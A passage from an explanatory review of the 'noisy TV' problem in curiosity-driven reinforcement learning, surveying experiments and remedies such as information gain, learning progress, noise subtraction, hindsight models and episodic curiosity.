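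### Unpredictable but not random

Burda and colleagues point out that the other lasting sources of prediction error (a weak model, poor training and hidden information) can have the same effect as randomness, even in a world that isn't random.

A lamp that repeatedly stays on for two steps and then off for two steps follows a perfectly regular pattern. But if the agent's model uses only the present image, it can't distinguish a lamp that has just come on from one that is about to go out. Its best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half, so the agent receives a reward of 1 bit per step forever. If the model also used the previous image, the reward would soon fall to zero.

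Schmidhuber described a related problem with things that are learnable but difficult. Prediction error stays high in parts of the world whose rules are so complicated that a model needs a very long time to learn them. A reward for error therefore draws the agent towards the hardest material before it has learned the easy parts.

A better model therefore eliminates some noisy TVs. The lamp stops being a noisy TV once the agent has a memory, but the eight-channel television remains one however good the model is.

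### Noise that is already there and noise on a button

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the problem a formal definition. They split the agent's next observation into two parts,

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε,

where g is a fixed function of the next state s′ and the action a, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the environment works. As ε gets larger, it accounts for more of what the agent sees, and a reward for error or novelty increasingly follows the noise. In *state noise*, the television is already on somewhere in the environment. In *action-triggered noise*, the agent holds the remote control and turns the noise on by acting.

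This definition covers fewer cases than the entropy result, because ε affects only what the agent sees. If a slippery floor sometimes carries the agent left instead of right, the next state s′ is itself random. That randomness may matter a great deal to any task the agent has, but even with a perfect model, the agent still receives an intrinsic reward equal to its entropy.

Hou and colleagues built a close equivalent of the eight-channel television from images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. They tested a recent novelty bonus that gives a larger reward for observations unlike those already in the agent's memory. The bonus stayed higher for the random digits throughout, so the problem can also affect rewards that don't use a forward model.

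They also measured how much less an agent explores when it can trigger noise. They used a simulated car whose state is its position and speed, and divided the possible states into 100 bins. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. An agent with prediction-error curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features visited 91% of the bins without the noise and 13% with it. An agent using random network distillation visited 46% without the noise and 28% with it.

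The first of these results is surprising, since inverse-dynamics features are supposed to leave out whatever the agent doesn't control. The likely reason is that the agent controls when this noise appears. A burst of random numbers is good evidence that the agent has just used the extra control, so keeping the noise in the features helps identify the agent's actions, which is what the features are trained to do.

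### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in their game experiments, so they built an environment to produce it, starting with a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent begins in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. When the researchers added a curiosity bonus, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

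Researchers tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random features and inverse-dynamics features. With long enough training, however, the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently.

The entropy argument alone doesn't predict these recoveries, and the researchers don't explain them. The extrinsic reward in this maze may be the reason. Once an agent had stumbled on the goal a few times, the +1 for reaching it could compete with the curiosity reward from watching the television. The maze experiment therefore probably understates how strongly a television would distract an agent driven only by curiosity.

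### Hooked on noise

Neural networks are imperfect learners, so an experiment with them can't rule out that a better learner would lose interest in the noisy TV. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested agents without this weakness, using small versions of idealised Bayesian agents that run in a web browser. Each agent keeps a list of the worlds it might be in, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures several steps ahead.

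The demonstration "Hooked on noise" compares three agents that ignore extrinsic reward on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The Shannon agent is rewarded for surprisal. The Square agent receives −q, where q is the probability it assigned to its observation, so it also prefers unlikely observations. The Kullback–Leibler agent receives reward only when an observation changes its beliefs about which world it is in. Aslanides placed a noise tile next to the starting tile. It emits random symbols from an alphabet so large that each symbol is less likely than anything the agents expect to find by exploring.

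The Shannon and Square agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignored the noise and explored normally, because it could learn nothing about the world from another random symbol.

Aslanides designed this grid to trap the first two agents, so the result doesn't show how often they would meet such a trap elsewhere. But a milder difference also appeared on a grid with no noise tile and a dispenser that gives a reward at random three times in four. When the agents modelled each tile separately, the Kullback–Leibler agent had visited 99% of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, the Square agent 87% and the Shannon agent 73%.

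### People in a random region

Many researchers have assumed that people are immune to noisy TVs. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* with 63 volunteers, and analysed data from 57. Each participant saw an image with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. The task was to find a goal image five times. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they would receive the value of each goal they found. They didn't know how many other images there were or how the images were connected.

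There were 58 images besides the goals. Six formed a path to the goals, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path. The other 50 made up the random region. At the fourth image on the path, one disk sent the participant to one of these 50 at random. At each image in the region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random image from the region. No goal could be reached directly from the region.

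The researchers also made sure that everyone found the same goal every time, by making the chance of reaching either of the others about one in a hundred million. They varied the goals' values at random across participants, so after the first search 21 participants had found the 2-franc goal and knew that better ones existed, 19 had found the 3-franc goal, and 17 had found the 4-franc goal and had nothing more to gain by looking around.

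The 2-franc group searched longest in the remaining four rounds and spent the largest share of its time in the random region. Its searches didn't get shorter from one round to the next. The 4-franc group spent less time in the random region, but some members kept going back even though they already knew the way to the best goal.

Many of the participants knew the way out of the traps. When the researchers asked them afterwards to draw the connections between the images, 30 of the 57 reproduced the entire path from the traps to the last image before the goals. At least three quarters drew any given link correctly.

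The study's exclusions make the result more convincing. Modirshanechi and colleagues removed four participants for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions, which they regarded as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If any of them were in fact exploring, the published figures understate how persistent people can be.

The 2-franc group's behaviour was less clearly unreasonable. These participants knew that better goals existed, and the random region was a plausible place to look. Seeing all 50 of its images takes about 220 random jumps on average, and trying every disk would take more. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational for this group to keep searching, but claim that the participants searched the random region too much, because they could have worked out how it behaved and then spent less time there.

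### Why novelty fitted best

To find out what was driving the participants, the researchers fitted four learning programs to their choices. The programs were identical except for the intrinsic reward:

- Novelty was −log of the share of all visits that had gone to the present image.
- Surprise was the surprisal of the present image, given the previous image and the disk clicked.
- Information gain was the change in the program's estimates of where each disk leads.
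- The fourth program had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic expectations.

The researchers fitted each program to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty program best described most participants, and it ranked first in each of the three groups. Information gain was a distant second overall. By the fifth round, the novelty program correctly predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing.

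Information gain did worse largely because it fades. After enough jumps, the program learns almost nothing from another one about where the disks lead, so it should stop seeking out the region, but the participants stayed interested. Novelty lasts much longer because there are so many images. A hundred jumps spread over 50 images average only two visits per image, while the participant passes through the images on the path in every round. A program driven only by novelty would tend to visit all the images equally often, so it would spend about 86% of its time in the random region, which contains 50 of the 58 images.

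Surprise doesn't fade either, and a surprise-seeking model reproduced several of the broad patterns, but it matched the details less well. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), by much of the same group, also found that novelty explained people's choices better than surprise, in an environment with no randomness. People can therefore get stuck in a random region for a different reason than a prediction-error agent does. If the region had contained eight images instead of 50, a novelty-seeker would have had much less reason to stay, while a surprise-seeker would still have received about 3 bits of surprise per jump. The experiment didn't vary the number of images, so it can't confirm this.

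Each program with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe the programs as ways of summarising the data and do not claim that people's minds work like the winning one. On the other side, a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, on which Hou and colleagues based their method, found that people keep track of how fast they are learning as they explore. Modirshanechi and colleagues count that study among the simpler experiments, in which one or two choices are enough to obtain the information. People may well monitor their progress in a small task and rely on novelty in a large one.

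### Is the fixation a programming fault?

Better engineering can partly solve the problem of an agent stuck in front of a television when there is a hidden pattern to learn, as with the lamp. When the display is truly random, the designer has to change the reward, because the agent is already doing exactly what it is rewarded for. The Bayesian agents in the browser got stuck even though they used no neural network, and even a perfect reward-maximiser chooses the random display in the alarm example of Viteri and colleagues. Improving the agent's planning would only make it better at finding the television.

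A drive that causes this fixation can still be a sensible one to have. *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2025), a preprint of the human study, points out that novelty takes little computation. In the experiment, a novelty-seeker needs one counter for each of the 61 images, goals included. To compute information gain, an agent has to estimate where each of three disks leads from each of 58 images. With 61 possible destinations for each disk, a full table has 10,614 entries. People may seek novelty because it saves memory and calculation, even though they waste some time in random regions. The experiment didn't test this hypothesis, for example by making information gain easier to calculate.

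The comparison with people also has limits. Modirshanechi and colleagues stress that their participants chose to move on to a new picture each time, rather than passively watching grey static. This is closer to changing channels, and the researchers liken it to endless scrolling on social media. The study offers no evidence that people would sit and watch white noise.

The participants also had a reason to leave the random region, because each goal paid money. The more the known goal was worth, the less time they spent in the random region. An agent with the same drive in a reward-free region has no known goal to return to.

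## Rewarding what can be learned instead of what surprises

An agent will lose interest in a noisy TV if its reward depends on how much it learned from an observation instead of how badly it predicted it. *Information gain* measures this for an agent that keeps a list of the worlds it might be in. Before an observation x, the agent gives each world w a prior probability p(w). Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability p(w | x). The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after and before the observation:

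IG(x) = Σ p(w | x) · log₂ [p(w | x) / p(w)].

If an observation leaves every probability where it was, the gain is zero, however unlikely the observation.

### Two coins

Suppose the agent can flip either of two coins. It knows the first is fair. The second lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, so either flip carries 1 bit of surprisal.

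A flip of the fair coin changes none of the agent's beliefs, so the gain is zero. If the second coin lands heads, the probability that it favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gain is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Tails gives the same gain in the other direction. The remaining 0.47 bits of surprisal is the entropy of a coin with a known 90% bias, and no number of flips will remove it. On average, the two coins pay:

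| Flip | Fair coin: surprisal | Fair coin: gain | Second coin: surprisal | Second coin: gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 3rd | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprisal has no reason to flip the second coin more than once, because the fair coin gives more reward after the first flip. If the agent is rewarded for information gain instead, it has no reason to flip the fair coin at all. It can expect a total reward of 1 bit from the second coin, which equals its initial uncertainty about that coin.

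In the noisy-TV calculation, expected surprisal was the entropy of the outcome plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. An agent can't compute this divergence because it doesn't know the true probabilities, but it can average the divergence over the worlds on its list. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that this average equals the expected information gain.

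They define the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If the second coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back at even odds. The second flip has raised its uncertainty by 0.53 bits, so the entropy version gives a negative reward, while the divergence version gives a reward of 0.74 bits because the agent's beliefs changed.

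### What theorists have proved about knowledge-seeking agents

A *knowledge-seeking agent* is an idealised Bayesian agent whose only goal is to learn which world it is in. Orseau (2011) proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* as an alternative to AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent reward-seeker. Unlike AIXI, it does not need a "teacher" to define its rewards. The idea of rewarding information gain is older than the term "knowledge-seeking agent", and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) also credits it to work that Storck and colleagues published in 1995.

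Of the two main versions of the agent, the entropy-seeking one is rewarded for surprisal and the information-seeking one for information gain. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking version. If every world on the list is deterministic, the two behave alike. Suppose the second coin lands either always heads or always tails. The first flip then carries 1 bit of surprisal and 1 bit of information, and later flips carry neither. The versions behave differently only when the world contains randomness, as it did in the "Hooked on noise" demonstration.

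*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites earlier results showing that both versions of the knowledge-seeking agent are *strongly asymptotically optimal* in all deterministic computable worlds, meaning that the value of what the agent does converges, with probability 1, to the best value it could achieve. For worlds with randomness, Aslanides lists an optimality theorem only for the information-seeker. Orseau and colleagues also proved that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas a Bayesian reward-seeker generally learns to predict only the consequences of its own policy.

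"Optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own reward. The theorems show that the information-seeking agent eventually collects about as much information as it can, but they put no limit on what it uses up or breaks in the process.

Even in deterministic worlds, the guarantee for the entropy-seeker depends on the agent rescaling its probabilities to allow for the chance that the world ends. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action returns a different symbol in each world, but only one time in ten. The second returns the same symbol in both worlds half the time. Otherwise, the world ends. Without rescaling, the agent values the first action at 0.43 bits and the second at 0.5, so it picks the second, which gives it no information about which world it is in.

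Neither agent can run exactly on a computer, because the list of worlds contains every computable one. For an agent with a finite planning horizon, Leike and Hutter proved only that a program can approximate it by revising its answer indefinitely, with no way to tell how close the current answer is.

### Several models instead of a list of worlds

An agent that learns from images uses a neural network as its forward model instead of a list of worlds. To compute information gain, it would need a probability for every setting of the network's weights. Hou and colleagues note that methods for estimating these probabilities take a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images.

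A substitute that takes less computation is to train several forward models on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ on what the models haven't yet learned. With pure noise, the models should all settle on the same average prediction, and the reward should disappear.

This works less well than the reasoning suggests. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) reports that the models in such an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too early. They can also take very long to agree about noise that takes many different forms. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ensemble withstood a noisy TV in a small grid world but not in Super Mario Bros., where random photographs on the TV distracted it and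 random pixels distracted it even more.

### Paying for improvement

*Learning progress* is the rate at which an agent's predictions improve. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding it in 1991, and in 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues turned it into a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. As Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) summarise it in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, the agent divides the situations it meets into regions, tracks its prediction error in each, and receives a reward equal to the rate at which the error is falling.

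Suppose the average error in a corridor falls from 10 to 4 between one batch of visits and the next, while the error at the television stays at 3. The agent receives a reward of 6 for the corridor, equal to the drop in error, and none for the television. It also receives none for a third region, where the error stays at 20 because the material is still too hard. The agent therefore starts with what it can learn now instead of the hardest material.

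The method needs sensible regions, because if the corridor and the television fall into the same one, progress in the corridor also raises the reward for watching the television. The method also compares two averages of noisy numbers, which can differ by chance. Some models improve suddenly after a long plateau, or get worse before they get better. Blad and colleagues point out that a reward for falling error would register no progress during the plateau and negative progress during the decline, although the model may be learning in both.

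In a test of a simple version of this idea, an agent chose which of four groups of images a classifier would train on next. The correct label for an image was redrawn at random from its group each time, so that 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels in the four groups were noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error chose the noisiest group far too often, and the classifier's total error over training was 23% higher than with random choice. An agent rewarded for the change in error avoided this, but it did no better than random choice and took longer to reach the same final error. Its choices swung back and forth as the estimates of progress fluctuated.

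### A second network that remembers old errors

*Learning Progress Monitoring*, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, replaces the regions with a second neural network. It works in three steps:

1. The forward model predicts the next image, and the agent records the logarithm of the squared error.
2. The second network, the error model, learns what this number was for similar observations and actions before the forward model's latest update.
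3. The agent earns the error model's figure minus the forward model's present one.

If an update halves the squared error, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For television static, an update leaves the error unchanged on average, so the average reward is zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A large reward can therefore accompany a small gain, although they call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, which suggests that a higher reward always means more information. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent from one moment to the next and follows a bell curve of constant width, which few real sources of randomness do.

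The argument for a second network is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues show that comparing the old forward model with the new one could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. But this happens only if the old model fits the new data better than the updated one does, which is impossible if the updated model fits the data as well as possible, as they recommend. It can happen when training is imperfect, so the second network may still help in practice.

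Learning Progress Monitoring handles noise well in experiments. On the handwritten digits, its reward for both the fixed and the random pictures reached zero after about 150 training steps. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, its agents reached 1,434 when a wall displayed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle triggered random photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, reaching 1,276 places, with Learning Progress Monitoring a few places behind.

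This robustness can come with weaker exploration when there is no noise. In the simulated car task from the noisy-TV experiments, the agent using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 76.5% of the bins without noise and 67.0% with it. Noise reduced its coverage far less than that of prediction-error curiosity, but without noise it ranked fifth of seven methods. With noise, it ranked first, ahead of the ensemble at 61.0%. That six-point gap could be chance, since each method had only five runs and the spread for Learning Progress Monitoring was 14.6 points.

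### Subtracting the noise

An agent can also keep prediction error as its reward and subtract the part that it expects to be noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a forward model that has two outputs. One is the usual prediction, μ, and the other is an estimate of how far the outcome will scatter around it, the variance v. The reward is

r = (x − μ)² − η·v,

added up over all the pixels x, where η is a weight that the designer sets.

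The display shows the numbers 1 to 8 equally often, so the best prediction is 4.5 and the variance is 5.25. With η = 1, an 8 gives a reward of 12.25 − 5.25 = 7 and a 4 gives 0.25 − 5.25 = −5. The rewards average zero over all eight numbers, so the agent gains nothing by watching.

The network learns v by minimising (x − μ)²/v + λ·log v. The first term penalises underestimating the scatter, and the second penalises overestimating it. The loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. With λ = 1 the estimate is right, and with λ = 0.1 it is, in theory, ten times too large.

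In the grid-world experiments, Mavor-Parker and colleagues needed λ = 0.1, and they set negative rewards to zero to compensate for overestimated noise. In an early version of the experiment with a noisy TV, the agent found 92 new states at λ = 0.1 but only 5 at λ = 1. Without the TV, it found 100 and 85, respectively. A designer who doesn't know what kind of noise the agent will encounter can't easily tune λ in advance.

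With suitable settings, subtracting noise kept the agent exploring despite random distractions. In grids of four and six rooms, one of the agent's actions replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. This barely affected the agent that subtracted noise, while agents using plain prediction error or random network distillation explored much less. In Mario and Space Invaders, where agents received no score, the method beat every other method tested when a noisy TV was available. Without the noisy TV, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better, because the noise-subtracting method predicted raw pixels.

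The principle also has a difficulty. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) point out that the agent observes only its total error, not the part that comes from having seen too few examples. The output that estimates noise learns from that total. If it adapts faster than the prediction improves, the agent subtracts learnable error along with the noise and loses the incentive to learn. The estimates are also least reliable on unfamiliar observations, where an exploring agent needs them most.

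### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the amount of noise by looking at how well an outcome makes sense in hindsight. In their example, a player bets that a hidden die will show a six, and loses. Nobody could have predicted this, but the player can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, and given that, the rules imply the loss. Someone who doesn't know the rules couldn't make this inference.

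One network takes the outcome of an action and produces a summary, Z, of whatever was unpredictable about it. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and Z. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a second term, which is large when Z depends on the state and action. The networks are trained to make both terms small. Without the second term, Z could be a copy of the outcome, and the reconstruction would be perfect even in a world the agent knew nothing about. The second term lets Z contain unpredictable information, such as the result of a die roll, but nothing that the agent could have predicted.

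Jarrett and colleagues proved that, with a small enough weight on one side of this balance, the reward is at least as large as the divergence between the world and the agent's model. The reward also falls to zero once the networks are as good as possible, if they are capable of representing the world. In practice, a third network estimates the second term by learning to distinguish real combinations of state, action and Z from mismatched ones. That estimate can be too low and becomes exact only with unlimited examples per training step, so the guarantee doesn't apply in full to the working algorithm.

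"Curiosity in Hindsight" added its method to BYOL-Explore, a strong curiosity agent that predicts features it has learned. In a small maze with four moving blocks, the original agent rarely got past the first two when the blocks moved at random. When doing nothing filled the screen with random pixels, it repeatedly chose to do nothing. With hindsight added, the agent explored the maze about as well as it did without noise.

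The researchers used "sticky" controls in Montezuma's Revenge, which randomly repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Without the game score, the original agent's exploration stalled immediately, while the version with hindsight found most of the rooms. With normal controls, the two agents did equally well. The differences with sticky controls are large, but they come from three runs per setting, and a wider test on ten difficult Atari games used only one run per game.

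### A noisy TV that nobody planted

Researchers added most of these televisions to the environments, but the Atari game Bank Heist has its own source of unpredictability. The player drives through a maze, robbing banks and dropping dynamite to stop the police. The banks reappear in random places each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, and the player can't tell when the dynamite will explode. An agent rewarded only for prediction error keeps driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite indefinitely.

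Both noise-robust approaches help here. Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the estimated noise from the curiosity reward, and the agent escaped the trap. In the version that predicts pixels, agents discovered that the police leave the car alone if it robs no banks, so they could explore for a very long time. Of the five runs, two explored the maze well, two explored it extremely well, and one stopped exploring. Jarrett and colleagues found that their agent scored far more than BYOL-Explore in this game, whether or not it received the score as a reward.

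### Watching the model change

Blad and colleagues measure learning inside the agent's forward model, a neural network. Each training example pushes the network's weights in some direction, called the gradient. Many training methods keep a running average of recent gradients, called *momentum*. Examples that share a pattern push in similar directions, so the average grows, while the pushes from random examples largely cancel out. A weight pushed by +1, +1, +1 and +1 has an average of 1, and one pushed by +1, −1, −1 and +1 has an average of 0.

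*Gradient-momentum coupling* multiplies each weight's latest gradient by the running average of its gradients, takes the absolute value, divides by a scale for that weight, and sums the results. The agent's reward is largest for an example that affects weights that are already changing steadily. This method doesn't need a second network or a division of the world into regions.

On the images with random labels, this agent chose all four groups about equally often, so it avoided the noise, but its overall result was the same as random choice. In a second test, each image had a fixed but arbitrary label, such as "dog" for a particular cat. The agent began with the groups where the error was falling fastest and postponed the slow ones, but the classifier did not learn any faster.

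Gradient-momentum coupling made a clearer difference in mazes of two to six rooms, where the agent also received a reward for reaching the goal. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so turning round reveals what its forward model can't predict from the previous view. Agents with prediction-error curiosity therefore earned a lot of curiosity reward by turning on the spot. In the six-room maze they did hardly better than agents with no curiosity, while agents that used gradient-momentum coupling still solved it. Blad and colleagues ran each configuration 50 times, far more than in most of the studies here.

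The method assumes that noise has no consistent direction over the period the running average covers. Noise that drifts slowly, or that changes with the agent's own behaviour, can be mistaken for a pattern. The test with arbitrary labels also points to a limit of all these rewards, which is that they can encourage real but useless learning, such as memorising that a certain cat is a "dog". A book of a million random digits holds about 3.3 million bits of information for an agent that can remember them, because each digit is unknown at first and stays fixed afterwards. A perfect information-seeking agent would therefore strongly prefer that book to a short manual for the machine beside it.

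### When there is nothing left to learn

Rewarding only what can be learned creates a new problem, because the reward runs out as the agent learns. The second coin yields 1 bit in total. Aslanides and colleagues ran their agents on a 10-by-10 grid where the only unknown was which of the 100 tiles held a dispenser. If all the tiles are equally likely, finding the dispenser yields log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and no further reward is available after that.

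The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its random output was the only source of surprise left. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so it was once again in a region without reward. It had no reason to prefer one action to another, and the software's tie-breaking rule made it wander at random.

In richer worlds the reward may keep shrinking without reaching zero. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 100%, the agent still gains about 0.007 bits from the hundredth flip and about 0.0007 from the thousandth. Where no other reward exists, even a tiny bonus would keep an ideal maximiser flipping to estimate the bias more precisely. Aslanides and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they gave the agent a less informed model. After 440 steps it had discovered over 90% of the maze, and it went on gaining information from tiles it had already visited.

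Learning agents run out of reward as well:

- In Mario, the agent that subtracted noise stopped making as much progress after its peak. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained the other curiosity methods for longer and found the same decline, presumably because the agents had no incentive to return to parts of the game they could already predict.
- In the maze with moving blocks, an agent using random network distillation reached all four and then, with its bonus gone, lost interest.
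- In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward from Learning Progress Monitoring faded as the agent used up the rooms it could reach. It jumped again after about 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new area.

Once the classifier had learned all it could, gradient-momentum coupling slightly favoured the noisy groups over the noise-free one. The running averages were close to zero for every group, but the individual pushes were close to zero only where there was no noise. Many programs rescale small rewards to a standard size, which could amplify this small difference into a real preference for noise, and the agent could then end up watching the television even with nothing left to learn.

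The reward for learning runs out as the world becomes familiar, which is useful when an agent also has a task to return to. An agent called BayesExp explores when the expected information gain is above a threshold and otherwise pursues its extrinsic reward. Leike and Hutter explain that the share of time it spends exploring tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a similar agent, Inq, whose probability of starting to explore is proportional to the information it expects to gain.

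In a reward-free region, the agent has no task to return to once its curiosity is exhausted. One advantage of this as a default is that a bonus of zero won't interfere with a reward the designer adds later. But the agent will then wander at random, which can do damage if something fragile is nearby, and the designer can't predict when the wandering will begin. That depends on how much there is to learn, and in a large or changing world the agent may keep investigating for as long as it runs.

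### Losing the way back

An agent can also run out of bonus while much remains to be discovered. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues named this failure *detachment* in their paper on Go-Explore, a method for games such as Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose an agent starts between two long corridors. It explores half of the left one, then happens to turn right and explores that one to the end. The bonus is now gone from the right corridor and from the first half of the left one, which the agent has to cross to reach anything new.

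This is no obstacle for an agent that plans well. If the new part of the left corridor begins 50 steps away and has 50 cells with a reward of 1 each, going back yields a return of about 24 at a discount factor of 0.99, while staying yields almost nothing. Most learning agents instead rely on estimates from recent experience, and training in the right corridor may have overwritten what they learned about the left one. Nothing near the start now rewards them for walking back. Detachment comes from this forgetting, so a designer can fix it without changing the reward, unlike exhaustion, which would affect even a perfect agent.

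Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places the agent has found and how to reach them. The agent picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then starts exploring. The original version returned by loading a saved state of the game, which works in a simulator but not for a physical robot. A robot would have to travel back itself, and it may not be able to if, for example, a door has closed behind it.

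## Novelty that the agent produces itself

An agent that runs out of new things to find can sometimes make them. It may have a button that produces noise, like the television's remote control. It may be able to go where noise that is always present has a larger effect on what it sees, or to produce an endless supply of things that it can learn but nobody can use. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't solve the others.

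### A filter for noise the agent cannot affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, proposed inverse-dynamics features to keep curious agents away from irrelevant noise. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. If its reward is its error in predicting pixels, it stays curious about the leaves forever because it can't predict where each one will be. They wanted features that describe what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but leave out things like the leaves.

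The agent learns the features by guessing which action it took between two successive images. The leaves move the same way whatever the agent does, so information about them doesn't improve the guess, and training doesn't favour keeping it.

The guessing task also keeps the features informative. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) reports that without it, the network gave every image practically the same features, which are perfectly predictable but useless. The paper also demonstrates how features depend on what the agent controls. The same triangle moves and turns on a plane while the agent controls nothing, the triangle's position, or both its position and its angle. When the agent controls the angle, a turn is the effect of an action rather than random noise.

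The filter fails when the agent can trigger the noise, as in the simulated car task, because the noise then helps to identify the action. The network computes the features of each image separately, so with the eight-channel television it can detect a button press only if the features record exactly which channel was on before and after. With such features it can recognise seven presses out of eight, missing only those that land on the same channel again. But the forward model can never predict the next channel, which probably explains why inverse-dynamics features did not protect the agents in the TV maze.

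The filter may also discard the other driver's car, because the car's movements reveal little about the agent's last action. Those movements may still matter a great deal to the agent's safety.

Novelty bonuses can have trouble with triggered noise too. Random network distillation should in principle tolerate noise because its target network always gives the same output for the same image, but random pixels hardly ever produce the same image twice. In Jarrett and colleagues' small maze, doing nothing filled the screen with noise, and the agent with this bonus explored much less. When the noise instead appeared by chance in a quarter of the frames, the agent was still sure to see the maze clearly in the rest.

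### Shooting at walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) found a case of triggered novelty by accident in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. They trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes with the simulator's standard set of nine actions, one of which fires a weapon. Agents with prediction-error curiosity and inverse-dynamics features learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, which produced images they could not predict.

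Savinov and colleagues then removed all extrinsic reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The curious agents scored 72, while agents with no bonus scored 191. Taking away the weapon raised the curious agents' score only to 87. In the videos, these agents tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The researchers suggest that this is because a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall. Removing one source of easy novelty may therefore just redirect the agent to another.

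Their own method, *episodic curiosity*, gives a bonus only for observations that take some effort to reach. It works as follows:

1. A network learns to tell whether two observations lie within a few steps of each other, using pairs of observations from the agent's own experience.
2. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. At every step, the network compares the present observation with those in memory and produces a similarity score C between 0 and 1.
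3. The agent receives the bonus α(β − C), where α sets the size of the bonus and β is usually 0.5. If the bonus is large enough, the observation goes into memory.

With β = 0.5, a familiar place with C = 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.4α, and a distant one with C = 0.1 gives a bonus of the same size. Changing the channel should earn no bonus, because the new picture is only one step away from the old one. In the maze without reward, agents using this method scored 475, compared with 796 for an agent that received its true map coverage as a reward.

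Savinov and colleagues also covered a quarter of the agent's view with a display. It showed either constantly changing noise, noise that changed only when the agent pressed a button, or a random picture from a fixed set at each press. In this test, the agents also received 10 points each time they reached a goal. Their average scores were:

| Bonus | No display | Constant noise | Noise on a button | 3 pictures on a button | 30 pictures on a button |
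| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Episodic curiosity | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| True map coverage | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 | 37.4 |

Even the agent with the true map lost about a third of its score, although noise can't affect its bonus, so much of the loss comes from the display making it harder to see and steer. This also makes the table a poor test of inverse-dynamics features. In theory they should work under constant noise and fail when the agent triggers the noise with a button, but the scores of 7.7 and 7.6 are nearly the same.

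Episodic curiosity did better than prediction error in every condition, but it scored less when the agent triggered the noise with a button than when the noise was constant, and less with 30 pictures than with 3. The comparison network receives only images, so it may classify an unfamiliar picture as a distant place.

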